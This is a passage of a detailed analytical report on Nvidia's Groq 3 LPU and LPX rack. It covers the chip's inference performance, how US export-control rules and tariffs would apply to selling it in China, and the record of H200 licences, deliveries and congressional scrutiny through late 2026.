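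The result also shows why memory bandwidth alone is a poor guide to a rack's speed. At 40 PB a second, the LPX could in theory read Gemma's 31 GB of weights more than a million times a second, but it produced fewer than 3,500 tokens a second. Most of the time must have gone to something other than reading weights, since the layers have to run one after another and the chips have to exchange results in each layer. One H200 could reach at most 155 tokens a second with this model at 8 bits, so the LPX, with 256 chips, was 22 times as fast as that limit.

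Total output was much less remarkable. At Hot Chips, Nvidia said one rack can decode 11,000 tokens a second with the same model, enough for about three users at the benchmark speed. One H200 would match the rack if it read the weights 155 times a second and produced a token for each of 71 users every time. That is another theoretical limit, and long prompts would reduce it a lot. Still, a handful of H200s could probably produce as many tokens as the rack's 256 LPUs if users accepted slower responses.

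### Production and supply

In March, Nvidia promised the LPX for the second half of 2026. The August announcement of full production doesn't show how many racks customers have received. Nvidia says Nebius plans to add the LPX to Vera Rubin systems. Groq intends to deploy the two together with the computer maker Dell. In the three headline points of its quarterly results on 17 November, Nvidia said that Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped" but didn't mention the LPX.

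Samsung makes the Groq 3 on a 4-nanometre process. Most other leading AI chips depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on HBM, and both are in short supply. Patel and colleagues argue that LPUs therefore add to what Nvidia can sell without reducing its output of GPUs. Nvidia could likewise make LPUs for Chinese customers without using the TSMC capacity or HBM that its American customers are waiting for, although it might have to divide its supply of LPUs between Chinese and American customers.

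### Using the chip without Vera Rubin

There is no known public test of a Groq 3 running beside an H200, an H20 or a Chinese processor. The LPUs send data to GPUs through the FPGAs and over Ethernet, a common networking standard, rather than NVLink, the private connection between Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia has also added the LPU to CUDA, its programming platform, and designed Dynamo to divide work among different kinds of processor. Nothing in this published design appears to tie the chip physically to Rubin, so Nvidia could plausibly adapt the LPU to work with other processors mainly by rewriting software, as The Information's sources said it had done.

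This may become harder with later chips. Nvidia plans for the LP40, due in 2028, to support NVLink. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia had no part in designing the Groq 3, and they expect it to design the LP40 much more closely around its own GPUs.

The H200 would be the easiest partner, because it already runs CUDA and the attention software that Nvidia's customers use. Nvidia has stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, so a buyer would have to use H200s that are already there. The main loss would be speed. If one user's KV cache takes up 5 GB, a Rubin GPU reads it in 0.23 milliseconds and an H200 in just over one. Even if the LPUs and the network took no time, the H200 would limit that user to about 960 tokens a second, compared with 4,400 for the Rubin GPU. The buyer could divide the cache among several H200s, but the GPUs would then have to exchange more data. H200s usually come in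 servers of eight, so a larger group would depend on slower connections between servers, whereas NVL72 joins 72 GPUs over NVLink. Prefill would also take longer, so users would wait longer for the first word of an answer.

Even with these losses, an H200 with LPUs could be faster than H200s alone, at several hundred tokens a second. But for a model like Kimi K2, the buyer would need about 2,000 LPUs to support GPUs that can already hold the whole model in a single server. That would make sense only for a company with many customers who would pay for speed.

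An H20 should handle attention reasonably well because its memory is fast, but its weak arithmetic would make it slow at prefill, especially with the long prompts that coding agents produce. A buyer could use H20s for attention and another chip for prefill, but would then have to coordinate three kinds of processor.

Software would be the biggest obstacle to pairing the LPU with Chinese processors. They can use Ethernet, but they don't run CUDA. Someone would have to write versions of the attention routines for them, adapt Dynamo to send them work and make sure both sides use compatible number formats. Nvidia knows the LPU's side of the connection best, but it has little commercial reason to improve a rival's product. The buyer would also depend on Nvidia for compiler updates whenever a new type of model appeared, and either government could interrupt that support.

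The simpler ways of dividing the work would reduce these problems. If the partner chip did only prefill, it would send the KV cache once per turn. A 5 GB cache would cross a 400-gigabit link in a tenth of a second, so a slightly slower connection would hardly matter. But the LPUs would then have to hold the cache as well as the weights. At 500 MB per chip, each user with a 5 GB cache would need another ten LPUs.

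Speculative decoding would put even less strain on the link, and the large model could stay on the H200s or Chinese chips, but the gain would be modest. Patel and colleagues say the method usually yields 1.5 to 2 tokens for each step of the large model. GPUs can already use the method without any LPUs, so the Groq chip would only save the time they spend guessing tokens.

The remaining option, using LPUs alone, is the best documented because Groq ran its cloud service on its own chips before the deal with Nvidia. The Gemma benchmark may also have used only LPUs. Nvidia credits the result to fast access to SRAM across the rack, which suggests that the LPUs did all of the decoding, but the company doesn't say which chips did prefill. At 8 bits, Gemma's weights take up 62 LPUs, or a quarter of a rack, and leave about 97 GB, enough for the KV caches of perhaps 19 users at 5 GB each. GPT-OSS 120B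 would also fit at 8 bits, but its feed-forward weights alone would leave only 13 GB for everything else.

Larger models would need several racks, and the links between racks are much slower than those inside one. StorageReview calculated from the March design that a rack exchanges about 14 TB a second in each direction with its two neighbours, less than a twentieth of the traffic it can carry internally. The LPUs would also have to do prefill. A rack has enough computing power for this, but prefill would tie up chips that the buyer chose for fast decode. Patel and colleagues think LPUs on their own are uneconomic for serving many users, but that some customers will pay a high price for the speed.

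A Chinese company could therefore use a single rack for small coding models, voice assistants and other services where people or agents notice every delay, or to test the chip beside H200s or domestic processors. The "small-batch shipments" that The Information described would suit either purpose, but would not be enough to run the largest Chinese models unless a "small batch" meant well over a thousand chips for one customer.

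## Applying the US export rules to the chip

According to The Information's sources, Nvidia could leave the Groq 3 unchanged for China because the chip already complied with US export rules. Anyone can check much of this against Nvidia's published figures and the text of the rules. The chip's performance is about twice the level at which Nvidia needs a licence to export it to China, but well below the limits that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, so a licence may be possible. The main doubt concerns a date that BIS included in its summary of the January rule but left out of the binding text.

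### Calculating total processing performance

BIS gives each kind of controlled product a classification number. AI processors come under 3A090, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full entry. The entry covers GPUs, accelerators, "text processors" and chips designed for a single application, among others, so it clearly covers an LPU, whatever Nvidia calls the chip.

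The main measure in the entry is total processing performance (TPP). The exporter takes the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises, in trillions of operations a second, and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, as they usually do in chipmakers' brochures. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

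Nvidia's technical introduction to the LPX gives 9.6 petaflops at 8 bits for a tray of eight LPUs. Each LPU therefore does 1,200 trillion operations a second, and its TPP is 1,200 × 8, or 9,600. Using the figure for the whole rack gives about 9,840, because Nvidia rounds its numbers. *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide from the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832, based on 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. An LPU's TPP is about three-fifths of an H200's.

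Nvidia often advertises speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. This can double the advertised speed, but BIS counts only the lower, "dense" speed. Nvidia describes the LPU's matrix units as providing dense arithmetic, so the 1,200 trillion figure is almost certainly dense. If it were sparse, the TPP would be 4,800, which is exactly the threshold for requiring a licence.

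Nvidia's figures for the LPU are for 8-bit calculations. AI chips usually run at half speed or less when the bit length doubles, so its TPP is unlikely to be higher at 16 bits. Even if the LPU were just as fast at 16 bits, its TPP would be no more than about 19,700, which is still below the January limit of 21,000.

### Why the chip needs a licence

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, whatever its size. BIS has a second test for less powerful chips, because a company could otherwise divide a large processor into several small ones. This test uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 comes under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more.

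The LPU exceeds the first limit, so its area doesn't matter. It would also exceed the second, because standard manufacturing equipment can't print a chip larger than about 858 square millimetres, which puts the LPU's density at 11 or more.

One exception lets companies send some controlled chips to China after notifying BIS. For chips with a TPP above 4,800, it applies only to products that the manufacturer doesn't design or market for data centres. Nvidia sells the LPU specifically for data centres, so the chip doesn't qualify. Selling complete trays or racks wouldn't help either, because BIS also controls computers that contain these chips.

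The export classification depends on what the chip can do, so it is the same whether Nvidia or Groq sells it. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia buys the finished LPUs from Groq.

### A weaker version and the April 2025 letter

Nvidia could avoid these limits by making the chip weaker, as it did with the H20. For a chip of the LPU's probable size, the TPP would have to be just under 2,400, a quarter of its present figure. At 8 bits, that is slightly less than 300 trillion operations a second.

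Such a cut would do little harm to the LPU's main strength, its decode speed. With its memory unchanged, the chip could still do two operations for every byte it read, which is enough to produce one token at a time. In theory, it could therefore answer a single user almost as fast as the full version, though it would be much worse at prefill and at serving several users together. This makes TPP a poor measure of decode speed. Both news reports describe a chip that has not been weakened, so there is no sign that Nvidia is considering such a cut.

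The letter that stopped H20 sales in April 2025 may already require a licence for a weaker LPU. Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The H20's interconnect bandwidth is 900 gigabytes a second, while the LPU's is 2.5 terabytes a second. A weaker LPU would come under the letter because of its links alone, even if BIS ignored its SRAM.

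It is unclear whether the letter still applies. Fortune (2025) describes the administration's July 2025 decision as a reversal, but the government had only agreed to approve sales. Nvidia still needed licences for the H20, which it received in August. BIS can withdraw such a letter privately, and there is no known public notice that it has done so. This makes little practical difference for the unchanged Groq 3, because its TPP is high enough to require a licence anyway.

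### The January 2026 rule and SRAM

BIS used to review applications for chips like the H200 under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided the exporter meets several other conditions. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that most other applications still face the presumption of denial.

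BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The LPU is further below both limits than either of them.

| | TPP | DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | about 9,600 | close to zero |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 GB/s |

The LPU's DRAM figure is so low because BIS's definition of total DRAM bandwidth leaves out SRAM. BIS defines it as the speed at which data moves between a processor and DRAM chips, whether these are in the same package, as HBM is, or elsewhere in the machine. If SRAM counted, the LPU's 150 terabytes a second would be 23 times the limit.

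As XPU.pub explains, Groq's chips have neither HBM nor ordinary DRAM, and a host computer loads the model into their SRAM. In an LPX rack, each LPU can also reach some DDR5 through an FPGA at about 12.5 gigabytes a second. That bandwidth may not count, because BIS leaves out memory that a chip reaches over a link already included in its interconnect bandwidth. If BIS took the strictest possible view and treated all of the LPU's links to other chips as links to DRAM, the total would be about 2,500 gigabytes a second, and the chip would still qualify easily.

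Leaving SRAM out makes sense because all modern processors have some, and it is always fast. By a rough calculation from its design, the H200 can read about 30 terabytes a second from the SRAM beside its processing units. If BIS counted that bandwidth, the H200 would fail a test that BIS wrote with the H200 in mind.

Another reason is that the LPU has so little memory that a buyer must import many chips to run a large model. BIS asks applicants to add up the TPP of all the chips in each item they export, according to a copy of the application rules that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. A full LPX rack has a total TPP of about 2.5 million, as much as 159 H200s, but less fast memory than a single H200. An official who looked only at TPP would greatly overestimate the rack's usefulness for large models.

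BIS's two numbers don't reflect how fast an LPU can run small models. A limit on DRAM bandwidth restricts how fast a GPU can produce tokens, but it doesn't restrict an LPU. With a model that fits in one rack, such as Gemma 4 31B, a Chinese company could get answers far faster from LPUs than from any eligible GPU.

This is a narrow gap in the rule. It matters for chips that hold a model in SRAM and have a modest TPP. The American company Cerebras also builds its processors around SRAM, but each one is the size of a dinner plate and far exceeds the TPP limit. BIS could close the gap by limiting the amount of SRAM as well as its speed, since the LPU has several times as much SRAM as a typical GPU. Public analysis of the rule has focused on the H200 and similar GPUs, and no prominent export-control analyst seems to have addressed SRAM chips in detail.

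BIS can also take SRAM into account without changing the rule. Case-by-case review lets officials consider the whole product, and BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. An official who knows what the LPU is for could reasonably ask about its speed.

### The availability date

In the rule's summary, BIS limits the new route to chips that "are commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. Nvidia first showed the Groq 3 in March and announced full production of the LPX in August, so the Groq 3 isn't eligible if the condition in the summary is binding.

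However, the date doesn't appear in the part of the document that amends the regulations. In that part, BIS sets the two technical limits and lists what the applicant must certify. It asks how many of the chips the company has already shipped to American customers, counting from whenever those shipments began, and limits exports in proportion to that number. A chip that went on sale in August 2026 could meet these conditions once enough units had shipped to American customers.

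Lawyers have described the requirement differently. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) treats it as a fixed date, applying the rule to chips on sale in the United States as of 13 January. Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* lists commercial availability among the things an exporter must confirm. The binding list of certifications does not include commercial availability, but under the volume limit an applicant with no US sales could not export any chips.

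The binding text is probably the better guide. American courts generally give it priority and use an agency's introduction to interpret unclear wording, and this wording is clear. The text's volume limit also achieves much of what the date would. A chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have no American sales, so the company could export none under this route. That prevents a repeat of the A800, H800 and H20 without excluding every new product.

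But Nvidia couldn't safely rely on this argument. BIS stated the date condition clearly, and its officials decide the applications. They could refuse one because they thought the rule was only for older chips, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review. Nvidia could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before applying, but neither has said publicly whether it has done so.

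The volume limit may also explain why Nvidia would want to leave the silicon unchanged. BIS compares exports with American sales of the same chip, which it identifies by TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, DRAM capacity in the package and peak power consumption. New software that lets the LPU work with other processors would change none of these, but a redesigned chip could count as a separate product with no American sales. The sources describe a standard chip with different software, which is close to what a company would choose if it wanted to use the January rule, although this doesn't prove that Nvidia had such a plan.

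### Shipping through the United States

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the new route applies only to exports from the United States. If Samsung made the LPUs in South Korea and Nvidia sent them straight to China, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. To use the new route, Nvidia would have to bring them to the United States first. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* reports the same requirement for the H200.

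BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies outside China, so Nvidia would have a better chance of selling LPUs to ByteDance for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia. That seems odd if the aim is to keep computing power out of China, but it gives BIS one set of conditions to enforce on a known route. A separate BIS rule covers Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

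### What Nvidia would have to certify

To qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia would have to give BIS the following, or commit to providing it before export:

1. the number of these chips that it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, their main specifications and an explanation of any changes since launch;
2. evidence that the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users;
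3. evidence that the total TPP it exports to China and Macau won't exceed half of the total for the same chip that it has shipped to customers for use in the United States;
4. confirmation that no military, intelligence or weapons user, and no company on the relevant sanctions lists, will receive the chips or use them remotely;
5. a description of how the buyer checks its own customers;
6. a list of intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries;
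7. confirmation that a buyer who rents out the chips will restrict access to models trained on them;
8. a description of the buyer's physical security;
9. the name of the independent American laboratory that will test every shipment.

If Nvidia left out these certifications, it would face the presumption of denial again. The January rule means a lot of work for exporters, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns them of "certification risk". Several of the certifications depend on what a Chinese buyer does after delivery, which Nvidia can't easily check.

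The volume limit would be the hardest condition for a new product to meet. Each LPX rack shipped to a US customer would allow Nvidia to export 128 LPUs, enough to hold a small model such as Gemma with some room for users' conversations. To export the 2,000 LPUs that a model like Kimi K2 would need, Nvidia would first have to ship about 4,000, or 16 racks, to American customers. Racks sent to Europe wouldn't count, which matters because Nebius, the first announced customer, is based in Amsterdam and has data centres in several countries. Machines in Nvidia's own laboratories probably wouldn't count either, since BIS refers to shipments to customers.

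The "small-batch shipments" that The Information described would fit within these limits, and larger ones could follow as American sales grew. The cap would not prevent a pilot project, but it could delay a large installation by many months.

The LPU has a supply advantage over the H200. In January, John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House China committee, wrote to the commerce secretary that the DRAM shortage would limit H200 licences, because exporters must certify that their sales to China won't leave American customers short (Bloomberg Government, *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says*, 2026). That shortage wouldn't hold back the LPU, which uses neither HBM nor TSMC's factories.

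That doesn't settle the question, because the condition covers factory capacity everywhere and delays to any of Nvidia's advanced chips. Other companies also use Samsung's 4-nanometre process to make products for the American market. If they wanted more capacity than Samsung could offer, Nvidia would struggle to show that its Chinese orders took no capacity from them. More obviously, Nvidia couldn't fill a Chinese order if doing so would make American customers wait longer for their first LPX racks.

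The wording of the conditions on trained models also fits a GPU better than an inference chip, so they would have less effect on the LPU than on the H200. BIS wrote them to stop a cloud company from passing on weights trained with the exported chips. A developer would use LPUs mainly for inference. It might use them to generate training data for a model, then adjust the model's weights on GPUs. BIS probably could not call the result a model "trained on" the LPUs, even if much of the computation had run on them.

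Testing should be simpler. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample that it chooses from each batch. BIS requires it to confirm that the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth are no higher than the exporter stated, but not to measure SRAM.

BIS consults other government agencies and can refuse even a complete application. It expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, and it has since licensed some H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the policy by saying that allowing H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia could make the same argument for the LPU, but a cautious official could reply that the H200 was an old product when Washington approved it, while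 the LPU is new and sold as part of Nvidia's latest systems.

### The 25 percent payment

According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent share for the US government. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government needed another way to collect the money. Sri (2026), in *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review*, reports that requiring the chips to be brought into the United States helps the government take its share without breaking this ban.

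The payment is an import duty. In the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain AI chips on national-security grounds. He exempted chips for American data centres, research, startups, public agencies and several other domestic uses, so the duty applies mainly to chips that pass through the US on their way to another country. Importers can often claim a refund, known as drawback, when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules this out.

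The tariff covers only two narrow ranges:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with DRAM bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second.

The H200 falls within the first range and the MI325X within the second. An LPU, with a TPP of about 9,600 and almost no DRAM bandwidth, is outside both. Under the January text, Nvidia could therefore bring LPUs into the United States, have them tested and export them to China without paying the 25 percent duty. But the duty also applies to products that contain a covered chip, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. If Nvidia imported a server that combined LPUs with H200s, the H200s would make it subject to the duty.

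Nvidia would probably lose this advantage if it sold many LPUs in China. Trump can change the ranges with another proclamation, and the January one raises the prospect of broader chip tariffs. His administration has twice asked for a share of Nvidia's Chinese sales, 15 percent for the H20 and then 25 percent for the H200. It would probably want a share of LPU sales too, and it could delay a licence until it had a way to collect the money.

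### What "complies with US rules" could mean

The claim that the chip complies comes from people whose exact words on this point are not public. According to Reuters, The Information reported that the chip "complied with U.S. export-control rules", while Tom's Hardware wrote that it "already falls within" them. After the March story, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026) called the chip "China-compliant". Many readers would take these phrases to mean that Nvidia is free to sell it.

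Nvidia would need a licence to export an unchanged Groq 3 to China, because the chip's TPP is twice the level at which the requirement applies. No plausible correction to the published figures would bring it below that level. If the sources meant that Nvidia could ship the chip without a licence, either they were mistaken or the Chinese version is much weaker than they said.

They more likely meant that the chip is within the January limits on TPP and DRAM bandwidth. This is true, and it would explain why Nvidia saw no need to alter the silicon. An engineer could call such a chip compliant, but its availability date might still exclude it, and Nvidia still had to apply.

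Nvidia could also have a licence already. Neither news report mentioned one, but BIS keeps applications confidential, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence against it. A company can generally accept orders while it waits for a licence, as long as it ships nothing, so the orders The Information described don't show that the US government had approved anything.

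## What happened to the H200, the chip that went first

Nvidia has already taken one chip, the H200, through both governments' approval processes under the new American policy. President Trump cleared it for China in December 2025, but deliveries began only the following summer. Nvidia had one quarter of substantial sales before it stopped shipping the chip in November 2026. BIS granted licences for hundreds of thousands of chips, but Beijing did not let most of them in.

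### From Trump's decision to the March restart

Trump's decision met resistance in his own party within two weeks. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20. The Groq 3 would qualify if Congress measured capability by TPP, because its TPP is about four times the H20's. At a hearing in January, Mast said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, Nextgov reported in *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

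Nvidia had meanwhile stopped making the chip. Reuters, in an article that Cyprus Mail reprinted in March, dated the halt to 2025 and, citing an earlier report, attributed it to growing regulatory obstacles in both countries. Reuters gave no month, so the halt may have come before Trump's decision or just after it. After its losses on the H20, Nvidia had good reason not to build more chips for China before it had orders. In January, Huang said he was still waiting for orders.

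In February the US government granted a licence for "small amounts of H200 products to specific China-based customers", Nvidia said in a regulatory filing. The company added that it did not know whether China would let them in, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

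Three weeks later, at a press conference on 17 March, Huang sounded much more confident. He said Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China", had received purchase orders from many of them and was restarting production. He said the outlook had changed in a couple of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). His quoted words did not specify which government had issued the licences. Reuters then reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Beijing had also given approval for many customers. CNBC reported that Huang had told it the same.

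### Licences without deliveries

By mid-May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, but none had received any, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The computer maker Lenovo and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had permission to distribute the chips. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Lenovo confirmed its approval to Reuters and that the Commerce Department declined to comment.

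Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that week, hoping to break the deadlock over H200 sales. Sources blamed the deadlock on guidance from the Chinese government and the buyers' own caution. New Kerala's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 Chinese firms* (2026) adds that requirements on both sides had hindered the sales. So the American conditions may have contributed to the delay, even though Washington had granted the licences.

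On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the first official confirmation of deliveries. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports had begun but that the number was "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Reuters also reported that day that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had received American approval to buy advanced chips from Nvidia or its rival AMD.

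By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in the preceding months. Reuters' sources also said small quantities were arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes. Chinese companies clearly still wanted the chip, as sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

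### What Beijing approved in March

Nvidia reportedly won Beijing's approval for the H200 in March, yet Beijing was reportedly still holding back the chips in November. These reports are easier to reconcile when compared with the deliveries.

| Date in 2026 | What Beijing had reportedly decided | H200s reported to have reached Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January | To import several hundred thousand chips, with preliminary approval for ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek | None |
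| March | To license "many customers" | None |
| May | To tell Chinese technology companies to wait | None |
| July | To allow limited purchases for training, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in total | "Very few" |
| Early November | To admit some chips but no large volumes | About 10,000 each at several companies |

Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cites a Reuters report for the January volume. At the time, Chinese officials were still settling the conditions for the preliminary approvals. AsiaOne attributes the July terms to The Information.

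The most likely explanation is that Beijing gave certain companies permission to order H200s in March but kept control over how many could enter the country and when. A Chinese company told Reuters that week that Nvidia had told it to go ahead and place orders, but that it did not know whether its government had given final approval. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics". Nobody in the Chinese government publicly confirmed an approval, and much of the evidence for one came from Nvidia, which wanted customers to order.

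Beijing may instead have fully approved the imports in March and changed its mind by May. This would also fit the dates, but it doesn't explain why a buyer was unsure in the week of the approval. The March reports weren't entirely false, since some large companies did get their chips later in the year. But Reuters overstated what its sources knew in the first sentence of its article, which said Nvidia had won approval to sell the H200.

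Huang's announcement was premature for the same reason. Nvidia had the orders and licences it needed to restart production, but no assurance that customers could take delivery.

### One quarter of sales

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress gave the figure on the 17 November earnings call, where she also announced the halt in shipments, Reuters reported. She said the company's forecast for the following quarter included no such sales.

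The sum is about 40 times what Nvidia had earned from the H20 under its 2025 licences. Four such quarters would total $9.6 billion, less than a fifth of the $50 billion at which Huang had valued the Chinese market, and Nvidia had only one such quarter. Kessler's testimony in July suggests that licensed sales earlier in the year were negligible.

Nvidia has not said how many chips the $2.4 billion represents, but the server prices allow a rough estimate. If an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan a year earlier, each H200 cost somewhat less than $40,000, including its share of the rest of the server. If Nvidia received between $25,000 and $35,000 per chip, it would have sold between 70,000 and 95,000 chips, which fits reasonably well with several companies having about 10,000 each.

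The Hong Kong stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same prices, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion, several times what Nvidia reported. Some of the chips may still have belonged to Nvidia, or been held by distributors that had not yet paid for them. The two sources may also have overestimated the number. If the figure is roughly right, Nvidia or its partners moved hundreds of thousands of chips to Hong Kong before Beijing had agreed to let them into the mainland.

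Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's restrictions are an obvious reason, because there was little point in adding to the chips already in Hong Kong. But Nvidia was also under heavy pressure in Washington after Huang's resignation. On the same earnings call, its new chairman, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board had also set up a national security committee. Nvidia later told Reuters that it had stopped "despite receiving some licenses", which rules out a complete lack of American permission as the reason but leaves other explanations open.

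### How Washington granted the licences

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give its confidential licence records to the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committee on request. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, two senior Democrats, had used this power to demand information about the planned chip sales (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under*). In July Kessler said his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications.

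Mast released the records on 19 November. They are the primary source for the widely reported total of 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips, which appears in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the total as "more than 879,000" of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to export, so BIS approved about a quarter. The rest were not necessarily refused, because some applications may still have been under review.

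The total covers approvals for the H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. It does not measure how many chips reached China. By the estimate above, Nvidia's third-quarter sales were roughly a tenth of that total.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. He referred to chips Nvidia and AMD had "shipped" to these companies, but the 31 percent is a share of the chips approved for sale.

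The Pentagon's list doesn't by itself forbid exports, and the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had granted their licences. Both facts weaken the criticism somewhat. Still, the January rule was supposed to keep the chips from military users, so one would expect BIS to have looked closely at companies the Pentagon was about to list.

The Commerce Department replied that it had followed the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complied with US export law.

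The committee also accused Nvidia of asking to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales. This is the committee's description of certain applications, and it doesn't establish that the companies had smuggled anything or that BIS approved the applications.

In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff at BIS in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Stanciuc's account includes no reply from Kessler or BIS.

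Even if the report is accurate, Kessler may not have broken any rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review sensitive applications along with BIS, and a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to a higher level. The objections would matter more if those departments had evidence about particular buyers, but there is no public record of what they said. The report was published in November and describes "recent months", so the pressure may have concerned applications later than those in Mast's records.

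Kessler had presented himself to Congress as stricter than his predecessors. In his written testimony in July, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he said that officials before the Trump administration had been "rubber-stamping" licences, even for sensitive technologies. He also said that his enforcement staff had more cases than they could handle. BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas to cover every kind of export to every country, and he asked for money to raise this to 65. With so few people, BIS has to rely heavily on what exporters and buyers promise.

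The New York Times checked some of those promises by visiting two Chinese companies that BIS had cleared to buy H200s. Its reporters found empty offices, and receptionists in the buildings did not know the companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Executives at the companies had links to other firms that the United States had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. One company, New Matrix, gave an industrial park in Beijing as its address but was not listed in the building's directory, according to a photo caption in The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

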